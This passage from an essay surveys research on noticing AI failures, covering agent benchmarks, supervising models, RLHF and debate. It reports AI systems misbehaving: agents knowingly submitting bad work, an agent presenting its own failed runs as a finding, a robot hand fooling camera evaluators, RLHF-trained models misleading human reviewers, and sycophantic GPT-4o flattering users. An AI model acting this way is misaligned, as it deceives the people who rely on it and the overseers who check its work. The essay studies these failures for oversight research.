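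*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack necessary information. Human experts removed or muddled three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without defining "quick". The agent can request any missing detail through a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague, but it must first realize that something is missing.

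When four leading models of early 2026 had all the details from the start, they completed 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the details, they completed 4% to 24%. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models on a longer list, completed 29%.

These agents lack the skill of judging when they don't know enough, and this failure rarely produces an error message. An agent that invents its own definition of a quick pit stop can write a query that runs normally and returns a believable count. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but this fell to 11% when it could read the question but not explore the database. Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work, so a reviewer who sees just the request and the result would probably miss many of them too.

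The researchers had another model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type. In one type, the agent submits work despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes reasoned that a database task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. When it had no way to ask for help, this type accounted for nine of its 20 failures in a category the researchers call alignment, which is a small sample. When the four models could ask, the type accounted for 37 of their 110 alignment failures on database tasks. The sorting model attributed many more failures, 363, to faulty reasoning. Its labels changed little when it repeated the sorting, and the researchers spot-checked them, but they don't report how often the labels matched people's.

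An agent that knowingly submits bad work may lack a skill or have the wrong goal, but either way the failure should be among the easier ones to catch. The problem shows up in the agent's written reasoning or in a failed test, and on the programming tasks the agents did not try to hide it. Someone who reads the run can find it, but someone who receives only the finished code may not. The faulty reasoning is harder to spot. In the GPT models, it came mostly from a wrong belief that the agent applied consistently, so the run may contain no sign of doubt.

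Developers can make this kind of incompetence more visible. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it 0.3 for each question that targeted a real gap, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and adding a final reward based on the share of gaps it had asked about. The model asked better questions, even on the kind of task it had not trained on, and completed more tasks.

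The benchmark graded the agents automatically, so it does not show whether a person would have accepted their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, by Hong (2026), comes closer to ordinary review by comparing six models' work with the standard that Epoch AI, a research organization, expects of its employees. None met that standard, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

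In an earlier round, six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from Epoch's work, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The two best met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. Some faults were obvious. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but designed a graphic so crowded with information that it was hard to read.

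Another fault was less obvious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. A blank answer is the sort of breakdown that premise 1 describes, but the agent's report presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. To notice the mistake, a reader would have had to open the runs or wonder why so many were blank. Epoch's staff found it while grading a kind of work that they do themselves.

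### How well supervising models notice failing runs

Few organizations can have experts check all of an agent's work, so many would like another model to do it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested such supervisors on honest mistakes. Small models acted as agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy alongside the current one, or a memo with an innocuous title that changed the promised delivery dates. An agent that overlooks the memo may refund the wrong amount, and the system will still confirm the refund.

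Five supervising models each watched 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action go ahead or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run, out of about 17 opportunities on average, and it did not know how the run would end. After an intervention, the original agent continued from that point five times. The researchers compared its success rate with the rate in five continuations that kept the agent's own action.

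| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted (of 62) | Good runs interrupted (of 25) | Rise in success on failing runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 |

Together the supervisors missed 4 of 310 failing runs and raised false alarms on 17 of 125 good ones. They did much better than Zhou and colleagues' volunteers, even though the agent's mistakes triggered no errors. But the supervisors saw every step, including which documents the agent had failed to open, whereas the volunteers saw only an answer.

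The strongest agent produced 18 of the 25 good runs and none of the failing ones, which could have made the supervisors' job too easy because they might have learned to trust its style. Canale and Soulis therefore added successful runs by the weaker agents for four of the supervisors. The supervisors interrupted 8% of the weaker agents' successes and 18% of the strongest agent's, the opposite of what one would expect if they were judging by style.

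The counts of interrupted runs overstate how well the supervisors understood what was wrong. They include interventions at any point in a run, but success rose by only 31 to 46 points. Some failures may have needed more than one correction. In others, the supervisor probably suspected a problem but hadn't found the mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, mostly intervened to make the agent read something, often early in the run, and the agent could then make the same mistake later. When the researchers showed Sol the same runs in full and told it that the runs had failed, its corrections raised success by 45 points instead of 31.

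False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where fewer runs fail. The strongest agent passed 92% of its first attempts at one set of tasks. If 8% of 1,000 runs were heading for failure and a supervisor had the same detection and false alarm rates as GPT-6.1 Sol, it would interrupt all 80 failing runs but also about 110 good ones, so only two in five interruptions would be justified. The false alarm rate is uncertain because the experiment included only 25 good runs.

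These supervisors were looking for oversights by agents that were trying to do the assigned task. Canale and Soulis did not test agents with wrong goals, so their results show that models can notice quiet incompetence, but not whether they notice it more often than wrong goals.

### When an outside check exposes the error

A defender of premise 1 could accept all this and reply that fluent errors are still easier to catch than wrong goals. Someone can run the code, redo the sum or look up the reference without knowing what goal the system is pursuing.

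Incompetence is easy to detect when the work violates a requirement that almost every user shares. Code has to run, sums have to be right, and references have to exist. A search will expose an invented reference whatever the reader wanted it for. This is why Zhou and colleagues' volunteers could safely judge easy additions and anagrams, and why anyone could see that the maze agent stuck in a corner had failed.

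Other requirements are specific to the task. Running the query about quick pit stops does not show whether it defines "quick" as the user intended. A reviewer must know the intended definition to see that the count is wrong, much as a viewer must know that the coin is the goal to see that the CoinRun agent has failed. The benchmark could detect the error automatically only because its designers had recorded the right definition. Likewise, tests that a team writes for an agent's code can check only the requirements that someone thought to include.

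Looking things up also does little to expose an omission. Anna could have confirmed that both her dates qualified for the tax break without learning about the deadline. Other errors take a lot of work to check. Some of Zhou and colleagues' science questions are at graduate level, and their writers designed them so that a web search would not settle them. Even with references, checking whether a real article supports the claim takes longer than checking whether the article exists.

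A reviewer can check a system without knowing the right answer or stating the goal precisely, by having it attempt the same task several times and comparing the results. Suppose a model makes random errors on 20% of questions and rarely makes the same error twice. Two attempts at each question would then disagree on about 36% of them, and nearly every error would show up as a disagreement. If the model instead has a fixed misconception about 20% of the questions, the two attempts will agree every time. A system that consistently pursues a wrong goal will also tend to produce matching results.

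Hägele and colleagues found that errors that vary between attempts make up a larger share of all errors when models reason and act for longer, and in several settings when models are bigger. If this holds, it gives premise 1 some support, because comparing attempts should expose many failures on long tasks while leaving consistent wrong goals hidden. But a single attempt may still look orderly. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for medical assessment, and several that looked excellent in one run failed outright in another, so a reviewer who saw only the good run would have ranked them among the best.

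Many errors do repeat, however. When agents in Canale and Soulis's simulation failed a task, the researchers had them try it twice more, and 78 of 124 failures recurred in at least one of the new attempts, though not necessarily in the same form. The strongest agent's failures were less stable. Only three recurred in 210 attempts at one kind of task, and even those runs usually succeeded when the researchers restarted them partway through. This is one comparison in a simulated shop, but it fits the idea that better agents fail less predictably.

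Asking a different model for a second opinion is a weaker check than it may seem, because both models can make the same mistake. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families shared correct answers but also made identical errors on the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlapped. On those questions, a reviewer could have taken agreement between two models as evidence that a wrong answer was correct.

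These checks work only if someone does them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking facts if AI is right often enough. Someone who verifies every answer from a model that is right 99% of the time will confirm about 99 answers for each error they find, and may reasonably decide to stop. The remaining errors then go uncaught, even if they would have been easy to find.

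Outside checks can also expose flaws caused by wrong goals. A test that triggers a flaw in an agent's code will catch it whether the agent made an honest mistake or left the flaw in because its reviewers wouldn't see it.

Premise 1 therefore holds for a narrower class of failures than stated. Incompetence is easy to notice when the system cannot produce work of the right form, or when the work breaks a requirement that nearly everyone shares and somebody checks. A reviewer can also find random errors fairly easily by comparing several attempts. But when a fluent system consistently does something that is wrong only for the particular task, a reviewer needs to know what the user wanted in order to notice the mistake, just as they would to notice a wrong goal.

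## When training rewards what reviewers approve

A system can make fluent errors through ignorance alone. But developers also train many systems on reviewers' approval, and this can make the remaining failures harder to recognize, even if neither the developers nor the system intends to deceive anyone.

### How approval lowers the recognition rate

Reviewers regularly overlook some kinds of error. A hurried reviewer may, for example, accept an invented statistic without checking it. Answers with these errors earn approval more often than answers with obvious errors, so training makes the overlooked errors more common. A second model, called a reward model, often stands in for reviewers during training, and it can learn to overlook the same errors.

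In the simplest version, developers keep the answers that reviewers approve and train the model to reproduce that mix. If s_i is the share of one kind of answer before training, and a_i is the chance that reviewers approve it, its share afterwards is

s_i′ = s_i · a_i / Σ_j (s_j · a_j)

In this invented example, reviewers approve every right answer, 10% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones. The table shows how one round of training changes 100 answers from a model that gets half of them right, and 100 from a model that cannot get any right.

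| Model | Right | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half right, before | 50 | 30 | 20 | 66% | 17 |
| Half right, after | 75 | 4 | 21 | 41% | 15 |
| None right, before | 0 | 60 | 40 | 66% | 34 |
| None right, after | 0 | 18 | 82 | 41% | 59 |

The recognition rate, r, falls from 66% to 41% for both models. The first model still improves a great deal, and slightly fewer of its errors get past the reviewers. The second cannot earn approval by being right, so it replaces obvious errors with subtle ones. Whether training does more harm than good therefore depends largely on whether the model can learn to give right answers, and a falling recognition rate doesn't show which is the case.

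Wentworth's argument about repairs implies that subtle faults will make up a growing share of those that remain. Training on approval can also create more subtle faults, as it does in the second model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) likewise predicts that when AI agents do safety research, optimization will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

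A model that could do the task properly but produces whatever reviewers approve has a goal failure called specification gaming. The failure looks like success because training rewarded that appearance. But if the model cannot do the task, approval training has mainly made its incompetence harder to notice. The two failures are hard to tell apart in practice, and the same training can cause both.

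### A robot hand in front of the camera

An early example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which made training on human judgements practical. Its agents learned video games and simulated robotics tasks without being given a score. An agent first acted at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of its behaviour and chose the better one. The system inferred a reward function that would explain these choices, trained the agent on it, and selected more comparisons where its predictions were most uncertain. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

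The method worked well for a backflip, which is easy to judge but hard to define. But according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The robot could learn to put its hand in front of the object without knowing that anyone was watching. Some of its early movements presumably did this by chance, the evaluators preferred those clips, and training made the movement more frequent. A hand that missed the object would probably have looked like a failure from the same camera, so the clumsy failure was easier for these evaluators to notice than the skilful one.

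The evaluators knew that the robot was supposed to grasp the object, but they could not judge depth in a flat image. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to show distance. Someone watching from the side would not have needed the lines. The recognition rate was low because of the camera angle, and it rose when the evaluators got better evidence.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

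In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on human reviewers directly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings.

One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version of it with a reward model built for this task and another with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. Another model wrote short programs. A pilot study had shown that reviewers usually tested a program with two or three simple cases, so the researchers rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

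The researchers then recruited 35 people to review the answers and 10 students with programming experience to review the programs. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the approval training. The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training.

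| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers recognized fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30% and from 70% to 52%. In the first experiment, the reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. The decline was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of the reviewers making more errors after the training. Reduced effort doesn't explain it, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

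Training changed the outputs in ways that made errors harder for reviewers to catch. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted reviewers to the error. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The programs became harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test its reviewer wrote. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of its reviewer's.

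Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. Correctness improved, and reviewers' false acceptances rose much less than under approval training. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made the wrong outputs convincing.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to the question-answering results. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so these models could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained saw a passage cut so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, it did not contain enough information to answer the question. That model was close to the invented one that gets nothing right, because persuasion was almost the only way for it to gain approval.

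When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose with the reward this time, from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers or retrain the programming model. They found that the training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

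In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that many developers shorten their training texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. Much real reviewing does work this way, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions. The experiment supports the claim that training on approval can make wrong answers much more convincing when a model cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot check. It provides little evidence of how often this happens when developers give both enough information.

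The model in the study probably gave most of its wrong answers because it lacked the skill or information to do better. Rewarding approval hid this incompetence from reviewers who had previously caught more than half of it.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Approval training had made the new version too eager to please users, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

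Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Before release, the new version did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so it missed the same problem. Running either check for longer would have produced more good results.

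Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, reported that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Because the numbers were favourable, OpenAI released the update despite these impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

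This was a goal failure by most definitions, since the previous version could give more balanced answers and nothing suggests that the new one had lost the ability. The new version passed a series of checks because it was good at earning the approval that some of them measured. The public still noticed within days, because the behaviour was common and the model had so many users that only a tiny fraction of them had to recognize the problem. If one weekly user in 100,000 had recognized it and complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. A rarer or less embarrassing form of sycophancy could have lasted much longer.

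### Critics and debates

Reviewers can use AI to help them find errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in other models' answers, mainly in computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it, however expert it sounded.

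CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language, and they spent about 50 minutes on each example, so haste does not explain the difference. The researchers think the reviewers sometimes lacked specialized knowledge and wrote less thorough reviews when working alone. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

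The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, second reviewers who read its critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critique did so only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where it had found a problem. Critics also invented bugs more often than people did, and more thorough critiques tended to contain more false alarms. People working with the critic raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone.

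A second method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked the genuine quotations. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

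| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the advisers and debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and using the one that a model expected the judge to like best. This is selection on approval, applied to each argument instead of through training. Model judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, as the approval mechanism predicts, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Telling the truth became the easier way to win when an opponent could expose a bad argument. Khan and colleagues caution that this depends on the verified quotations, since otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

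In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' programs and puzzle solutions, with nothing hidden from the judge. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, reducing the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

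In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often once a critic had given its opinion, and relied on that opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result shows how an assistant can replace a reviewer's checking without improving on it.

These experiments mostly measure how well judges assess finished arguments, but a model trained against an assisted judge might find new blind spots. The evidence on this is recent and mixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and the first replies before a judge decides. Training this way led to less *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming, than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,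 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues describe an experiment in which training with a weak AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### When the reviewer has the wrong standard

The reviewers in most of these studies knew what a good answer was but lacked the time, skill or information to recognize one. Other reviewers are mistaken about what counts as good. Some of these have the facts wrong, and an opponent with evidence may be able to correct them.

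Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 human judgements on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. They had about half of the judges start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, and a single adviser slightly reduced it.

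Debate therefore does more than save time, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalyses earlier research that seemed to show that simple forms of assistance help human reviewers. It concludes that the reviewers probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

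A bias in how people judge arguments is harder to correct than a false belief, because it affects how they judge the debate itself. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side's case included a cognitive bias. Of the judges who did not decide on the basis of inconsistencies in the debate, 63% sided with the biased debater. Judges who did decide on that basis sided with the biased debater in only 2 of 8 cases, but 8 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Only 13 of 194 written explanations mentioned a bias, and noticing it did not seem to help, since 8 of those 13 judges still sided with the biased debater.

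Adding reviewers does not solve this problem if they share the same standard, which is why *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats systematic errors separately from random ones. If all the reviewers prefer flattery, adding more will only make the wrong answer look more certain. More diverse reviewers may help. When Carro and colleagues had panels of judges deliberate, members who began in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of a wrong minority corrected theirs if the judges were similar, but less often if the panel was diverse.

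The standard may also be wrong because it measures something other than what the designers want. If a critic learns from the ratings of the viewer who thinks CoastRunners is a contest to hit targets, it will point out every target the boat misses and never mention that the boat has stopped racing. With the critic's help, the viewer will get better at detecting when the boat is bad at hitting targets but no better at detecting its wrong goal, which widens the gap that the common claim describes.

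A critic trained to predict which replies users would like would probably have given the flattery in the GPT-4o update high scores, and giving users more time to rate each reply might have changed little. OpenAI already had a better standard in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave that explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A critic that compared replies with the Model Spec could have flagged the flattery before release. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user ratings look good.

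## Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

A reviewer who sees the CoinRun agent run past the coin knows that it has failed but not what to repair, because two different faults could produce the same run. If the agent runs well but its goal is to reach the right-hand end, its developers need to change that goal. If its goal is to get coins but it can't recognize one in an unfamiliar place, they need to train it to do so.

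### Why watching is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is very general. They were writing about people, whose preferences an AI system might try to infer from what they do, but the mathematics applies equally to a program. They describe an agent as a combination of two parts. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns that reward function into a policy π, and it contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

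p(R) = π

An observer sees only the agent's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore its reward function and produce π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any goal. Watching for longer wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict everything the agent will do.

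Armstrong and Mindermann find that absurd explanations of an agent's behavior are among the simplest, so preferring simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. In CoinRun, one such explanation is that the agent has no goal and just runs right. Another is that its goal is to take exactly the actions it takes, so it never makes a mistake. A third is that its goal is to avoid everything it does, and it always picks the option that serves that goal worst.

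Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. An agent that seems to plan well and want to reach the right-hand end might instead want to avoid that end but always plan as if it wanted to get there. Describing this second agent takes only two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the absurd ones, because the acceptable ones have to specify how strong each of the agent's biases is.

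People still judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible planning, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agent and device explanations also depends on such assumptions, because it fixes in advance how an agent plans and how likely each goal is.

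Shared assumptions are enough to rule out the explanation that an agent hates everything it does. The choice that matters in CoinRun is between an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end and one that wants the coin but can't recognize it when it has been moved. Shared assumptions don't help much with that choice, because both explanations are sensible.

### Evidence from experiments

The theorem is about an observer who can only watch, but developers can also experiment. One commenter on *2-D Robustness* thought people can usually tell the two kinds of failure apart, and gave fine-tuning and prompting as examples of how researchers do it.

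Another commenter there proposed a way to measure a system's skill. Researchers would infer the system's apparent goal from its behaviour, train a new system on that goal, and count the training steps the new system needs to perform as well as the original. But methods for inferring a goal usually assume that the system is fairly good at pursuing it. If an agent sought coins but could not recognize them, such a method would infer that its goal was to reach the right-hand end, and the agent would be rated as highly skilled.

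Some checks can at least rule out a general breakdown. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports two for agents that scored poorly on levels where the intended and proxy goals diverged. The agents still performed well on levels where the two goals call for the same behaviour. The researchers also calculated how well each agent did at the proxy goal on the levels where the goals diverged, and the results suggested that the agents were still skilled enough to pursue it. A broken agent would have failed both checks. But a CoinRun agent whose goal was to get the coin, and which could not recognize a coin that had been moved, would pass both, because it doesn't need to recognize a coin that is always at the end of the level.

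Looking inside the agent doesn't necessarily show whether it has a wrong goal or lacks a skill, either. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin, which suggests that it cannot recognize one. But an agent whose only goal was to move right would not have needed to learn about coins. The CoinRun agent may well have the wrong goal and also lack the skill, since the same training would produce both.

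Researchers can test a language model's abilities separately from its behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two kinds of fine-tuning that make models behave badly. Models trained on incorrect advice did worse across the subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models trained on text written in a malicious character scored almost exactly the same as before, so a loss of knowledge cannot explain their bad behaviour.

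*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how tests of misalignment can mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal. Many of them count an answer as misaligned if it differs from a reference answer, so a model that has forgotten a fact, or has become worse at resisting a misleading user, looks more misaligned even if its disposition is unchanged. The paper's benchmark therefore flags any fine-tuned model whose ability score is more than five percentage points below that of the original model. Larger drops in ability tended to accompany larger changes in measured behaviour. However, a broad test of ability can miss the one skill that matters. The CoinRun agent, for example, would pass any general test of running and jumping.

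### The retraining test

Shah and colleagues' definition of capability suggests a more direct test, which is to tune the system briefly on the intended behaviour. If it learns the behaviour much faster than it would when trained from scratch, it already had the skill, and otherwise it did not.

To apply this to CoinRun, a tester would continue training the failing agent on levels with moved coins and train a new agent on the same levels. If the new agent needs 200 million time steps to learn the game and the failing agent starts collecting coins after 1 million more, the failing agent seems to have already had nearly all the necessary skill.

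The result is harder to interpret if the agent has some of the necessary skills but not others. Suppose the new agent spends 180 million steps learning to run and jump, and 20 million learning to recognize coins. A failing agent that runs and jumps perfectly but cannot recognize coins would catch up in 20 million steps, a tenth of the new agent's total. Because it catches up so quickly, the test might classify its missing skill as a wrong goal. It would be better to compare its catch-up time with the time needed to learn the doubtful skill alone, but the tester would have to know which skill is in doubt.

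Published experiments on CoinRun come close to the retraining test but don't complete it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth, and it learned to find coins anywhere in the level. This shows that such an agent can learn the skill, but not that the original agent already had it. Armstrong and colleagues used their own algorithm to train an agent on the usual levels, then let it keep learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards. It learned to go for the coin. The retraining test would also require comparing how much extra learning this agent needed with how much an untrained agent would need.

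Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional and admit that what counts as quick tuning is a "thorny question". Their example is an imaginary assistant that books flights for Alice. It scores each flight by weighting the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Alice hates stops and also dislikes night flights and high prices. In both bookings the assistant learned from, she chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. The assistant concludes that she dislikes stops but likes paying more and flying at night, which fits both bookings perfectly. On its next task, it books the worst flight available.

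Here, tuning means changing the three weights. Some setting of them matches what Alice wants, so the assistant was capable of booking the right flight and failed because its goal was wrong. But no setting would make it choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it doesn't count daytime flights, so failing at that task would show a missing capability.

The line is less clear in a large neural network, because extra training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. A failed attempt is also ambiguous, because the prompt may have been poor or the system may have deliberately held back. Sometimes the original record makes the test unnecessary. For example, Gopher needlessly asked the user what 6 was, but it correctly added 6 and 2 after the user answered, so the question did not come from an inability to do the sum.

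The test also requires someone to know the intended behaviour well enough to prompt or train for it. It can therefore help diagnose a failure that someone has already noticed, but it is much less useful for detecting one.

### Does the same error come back?

Running a system several times on the same task gives another clue. Hägele and colleagues, who split errors into bias and variance, call the share due to variance *error incoherence*:

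error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Statisticians usually calculate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one trained model repeatedly on the same question. The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer, and the variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their average.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
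|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 14, 14, 10, 14 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 6, 14, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The researchers adapted this calculation to tasks whose answers are not numbers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities the model gave to the options. For programming, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions on topics such as self-preservation and whether the model would accept changes to its objectives.

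On every task, error incoherence rose with longer reasoning or more actions. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were at least as inconsistent as smaller models' errors, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner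 than they learned to reach it reliably.

A reviewer who compares four attempts at a question and finds the answers 6, 14, 8 and 12 can tell that they cannot all be right. If all four attempts give the same wrong answer, 14, their agreement may make the reviewer more confident in it.

Averaging has a similar limit. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. In the middle row of the table, averaging ten answers at a time would reduce the variance from 3 to 0.3 and leave the squared bias at 9, so variance would make up only about 3% of the remaining error. A company that routinely reruns its systems and combines the results will therefore be left mostly with consistent errors, which another rerun will not expose. Rerunning may also be impossible after an agent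 does something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

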